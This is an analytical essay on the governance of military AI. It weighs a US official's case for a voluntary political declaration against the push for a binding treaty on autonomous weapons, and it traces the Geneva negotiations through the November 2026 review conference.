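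Stewart preferred to begin with conduct that states already agree is harmful. With anti-satellite tests, she hoped governments would first make a political commitment and then write it into domestic law, which would make a treaty easier to discuss. When the interviewers asked whether she saw a place for a binding agreement on AI, she answered "eventually, yes", if states could agree on the best way forward.

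That condition gave Washington a good deal of control over the timing, because the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons worked by consensus and the United States could itself withhold the agreement Stewart was waiting for.

### How the declaration fitted with the Geneva talks

Kimball and Giacomo asked whether the declaration was compatible with efforts to get a treaty. Stewart said she saw them "all as consistent". The United States had supported Austria's 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons at the UN, and it supported the expert talks in Geneva. The declaration instead covered the full range of military AI, including personnel decisions.

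As far as the texts go, Stewart was right. Nothing in the declaration stops a government from seeking a treaty, and Austria took part in both efforts. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, said in its May 2021 position that policy standards and good practice guidance could complement new legal rules (ICRC, 2021). But the ICRC wanted such measures alongside new law, while Stewart proposed starting with them.

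Stewart also rejected the idea that the United States was "pushing back on legally binding instruments" for emerging technologies. That claim is hard to reconcile with the US record in Geneva. *Dueling Views on AI, Autonomous Weapons* (Klare, 2023) lists the United States and Russia among the states that opposed a new protocol on autonomous weapons. Their opposition prevented the expert group from sending a draft to the full membership. In March 2023, the United States and four allies offered a proposal that drew heavily on the declaration. It would have treated the use of autonomous weapons as lawful if states had taken effective measures to prevent violations of the law of war.

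The United States could support the Austrian resolution without changing its position, because the resolution did not call for negotiations. The UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which welcomed the resolution, acknowledged this in a post quoted by Computer Weekly. The United States objected to the binding rules that other governments were asking for, but Stewart may have meant that it had no objection to binding rules in principle.

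### The case for binding rules

Austria, most Latin American countries and members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mainly developing states, wanted legally binding rules. Latin American and Caribbean officials met in Belén, Costa Rica, in February 2023 and called for the urgent negotiation of a treaty with both prohibitions and regulations. Klare reports that in Geneva the next month, Austria, Pakistan and others disputed the American premise that autonomous weapons could comply with the law of war and help protect civilians. Austria wanted to prohibit systems that are not under effective human control at all times and that select people as targets in a way that violates their dignity.

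In an advocacy paper of August 2026, the ICRC (2026) says it wants to prevent the use of the most unacceptable autonomous weapons, not ban all of them. Swissinfo's *We have a unique opportunity to regulate autonomous weapons* explains the two-tier approach that the ICRC favours. A treaty would prohibit weapons that directly target people and weapons whose effects users cannot control, for instance because the machine learns on its own. It would strictly limit the design and use of all other autonomous weapons.

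Campaigners also argue that waiting does harm. In October 2023, the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. A year later, Stop Killer Robots (2024), an international coalition of campaign groups, told the UN that states must not delay any longer. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) was arguing that "nothing less" than negotiations would do, because autonomous weapons were reaching the battlefield and governments had a widely supported text to start from.

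Voluntary rules don't have to delay a treaty, since a government can work on both at once. But Klare pointed out that a stalemate gives developers time to perfect their weapons and sell them. If norms have to mature before anyone starts drafting a treaty, armies may by then have bought the weapons, trained with them and come to depend on them, which would make their governments less willing to accept limits.

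### Definitions and speed

Stewart's point about definitions is an argument against a treaty on every military use of AI, but the governments pressing for law in Geneva wanted one on autonomous weapons, which a treaty can define by what they do. The ICRC (2026) defines them this way in a March 2026 paper, in almost the same words as the Pentagon's directive. This definition applies whether the software uses machine learning, hand-written rules or a method not yet invented. American officials have been approving or rejecting weapons under the directive for years.

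People still disagree about what the category includes. But the declaration's definitions are loose too, and the US government did not see that as a reason to withhold it. A binding treaty does need more precise definitions, because a government may be held accountable for breaking it.

The chemical weapons comparison supports the case for a treaty more than it supports Stewart's case against one. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, whether or not a schedule lists it. The schedules mainly determine which chemicals members must declare and open to inspection. Novichok agents were therefore illegal as weapons before members added them to the schedules. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise combine a lasting general rule with a technical annex that members revise.

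Such revisions can be slower under a treaty than under a voluntary declaration, though. US officials rewrote the declaration within nine months, while members of the chemical weapons treaty took well over a year after the attack on the Skripals to add the Novichok families. That speed helps only if officials use it, and no further revision of the declaration has appeared since November 2023, although AI has changed greatly.

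Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, made the same observation as Stewart but drew the opposite conclusion. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," he said after the Geneva conference of November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil had co-sponsored a proposal to start negotiating, and Meyer saw the problem as diplomats being too slow.

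### Can an unverifiable treaty work?

The argument about compliance is harder to answer. A drone that waits for a pilot's order and a drone that picks its own targets may be the same aircraft with different software, so an inspector might not be able to tell them apart. If a treaty banned the second kind, an army that complied would give up a capability that other armies could keep without being caught.

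Yet the laws of war have some effect even without routine inspections. Military lawyers apply them when advising commanders, and courts can try people who break them. New rules could also bring practical benefits that don't depend on inspecting a rival's software. The ICRC expects them to clarify what developers may build, spare developers costly redesigns and give countries shared standards.

The declaration has no verification either, so the difficulty of checking compliance is a reason to expect less from any agreement on military AI. It favours a voluntary agreement only where obeying the rule would put a state at a disadvantage. A ban on weapons with uncontrollable effects should make little difference to a careful army, because its commanders would not want them anyway. Giving up autonomous weapons that target people could be a much greater disadvantage, especially in a war where the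 enemy jams the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Stewart did not distinguish between these cases, and her argument against a treaty is much stronger in the second.

Making an agreement legally binding does not guarantee compliance either. Stewart spent much of the interview on New START, a binding treaty with inspections, which Russia had suspended. She said that because the United States could not carry out the treaty's verification procedures, she could no longer be as confident that Russia was staying within its limits.

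### Lavender

The last question was about Lavender, the Israeli targeting system whose output people were reportedly not checking carefully. The interviewers asked Stewart whether this was the kind of automation bias that the declaration says states should avoid, not whether the reports were accurate.

Stewart called automation bias something "we would hope countries can take steps to prevent". She did not add that the practice, if it was as described, fell short of the declaration, though she could have said so without judging the reports.

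Measure G, on training, fits best. An army could give every targeting officer a good course on automation bias and then send each of them so many targets that they have only a minute for each. It could still say that it had followed measure G, which sets no minimum review time and no maximum number of targets. Measure E's standard of "appropriate care" is just as loose. Neither measure could make the army slow down, publish the system's error rate or stop using it during an investigation. Israel had not endorsed the declaration, so it had not promised even the training, although the law of war still applied to it.

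A treaty on autonomous weapons might not have helped. The usual definition covers systems that select and engage targets without further human action, so a system probably falls outside it if an officer approves each target, however carelessly. The ICRC lists the use of AI in targeting among the trends that could weaken human control, but a treaty would have to cover more than autonomous weapons to address it. Stewart's case for a broader text is good on this point, because the declaration at least covers software that advises a human, even if it places few demands on the army using that software.

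### A system moved to a new use

Stewart herself gave the other example, in which an army designs an AI system for one purpose and then switches it to another during operations "without changing anything about the AI". She called this risky because the system is then working in an environment it wasn't designed for.

Software that counts trucks in aerial photographs could help planners estimate how busy a road is. If it mistakes a few buses for trucks, the estimate will be slightly wrong. If a commander uses the same software in a war to choose trucks to bomb, each mistake may kill a busload of people, even at the same error rate. Andrew Reddie made a similar distinction in an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations. He said that a bad decision about refitting a transport vessel gets somebody shouted at, while the same kind of failure matters far more in other applications.

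Under measures H and I, which cover defined uses and testing, the army should define the new use and test the software for it before the first strike. An official in an endorsing state's defence ministry could cite both measures to object to the switch, so the declaration is more useful here than it was for Lavender.

But the ministry defines the software's purpose. If it had described that purpose as "analysis of aerial imagery", the commander could claim that choosing targets was the same use. The declaration could not force the ministry to write a narrower definition, or to withdraw the software until the tests were finished. Outsiders would probably never learn of the change. The treaty the ICRC wants would apply only if the software also launched the attacks itself.

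### The treaty talks up to November 2026

Support for action on autonomous weapons remained broad after the interview. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to three, with 15 abstentions, to create a new forum for discussing these weapons. Human Rights Watch (2024) saw the vote as a reason for states to open treaty negotiations. In November 2025, an Assembly committee passed another resolution on the weapons by 156 votes to five, with eight abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

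The change of administration only partly explains why the United States turned against the resolution that year, because the text had also become more demanding. It called on the Geneva talks to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The resolution Stewart cited had not done so. *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, from Stop Killer Robots, reports that support in the committee rose again in autumn 2026.

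The decision lay with the 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the expert group had been meeting. The treaty adds rules on particular weapons through protocols. In August, the ICRC (2026) judged that the group's draft elements reflected areas where governments had converged, although it wanted a future treaty to contain more. In September, the group adopted a much weaker report.

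Before the convention's review conference in November, 50 states led by Ireland proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol that year. The United States largely preferred to let each state impose its own controls in line with the law of war, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarizes reporting by *The Guardian*. Stewart had offered more than this, since the declaration at least gives governments a common list of measures.

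Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The most detailed account of what happened next is Løvold's (2026) *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, and his account relies partly on what delegates told one another in the corridors.

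The proposal before the conference was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, its key words were all in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed text. On Friday, the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term few people seemed to understand, and overnight it was weakened to "an instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, both phrases were gone, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

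The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The Associated Press reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people might see the glass as half empty. The talks now have until 2028. Løvold says Russia and the United States chipped away at the text together and blames both, but the objections he reports from the last hours came from Russia.

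Stewart had expected governments to reach a common understanding first and write law afterwards. By November 2026, most of them understood autonomous weapons well enough to want to start writing, but the consensus rule let a few military powers block them. The final dispute was over whether to negotiate at all and whether to mention prohibitions, and had little to do with the meaning of AI or the speed of its development. Governments also disagreed over whether a new text should create rules or mostly clarify existing ones, which is closer to the lack of agreement that Stewart described. Even so, more years of norm-building would not obviously have changed Russia's instructions to its delegation.

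Supporters of a treaty have other routes. In 2023, Klare suggested the General Assembly because it decides by majority vote. Stop Killer Robots points to a procedure that lets 65 members of the convention call a negotiating conference open to all states. The 98 supporters exceed that number, although some may not want to proceed without the main military powers. A treaty made this way would bind only the countries that joined it. To influence Russia or the United States, its members would have to rely on the same public pressure that Stewart had hoped the declaration would create.
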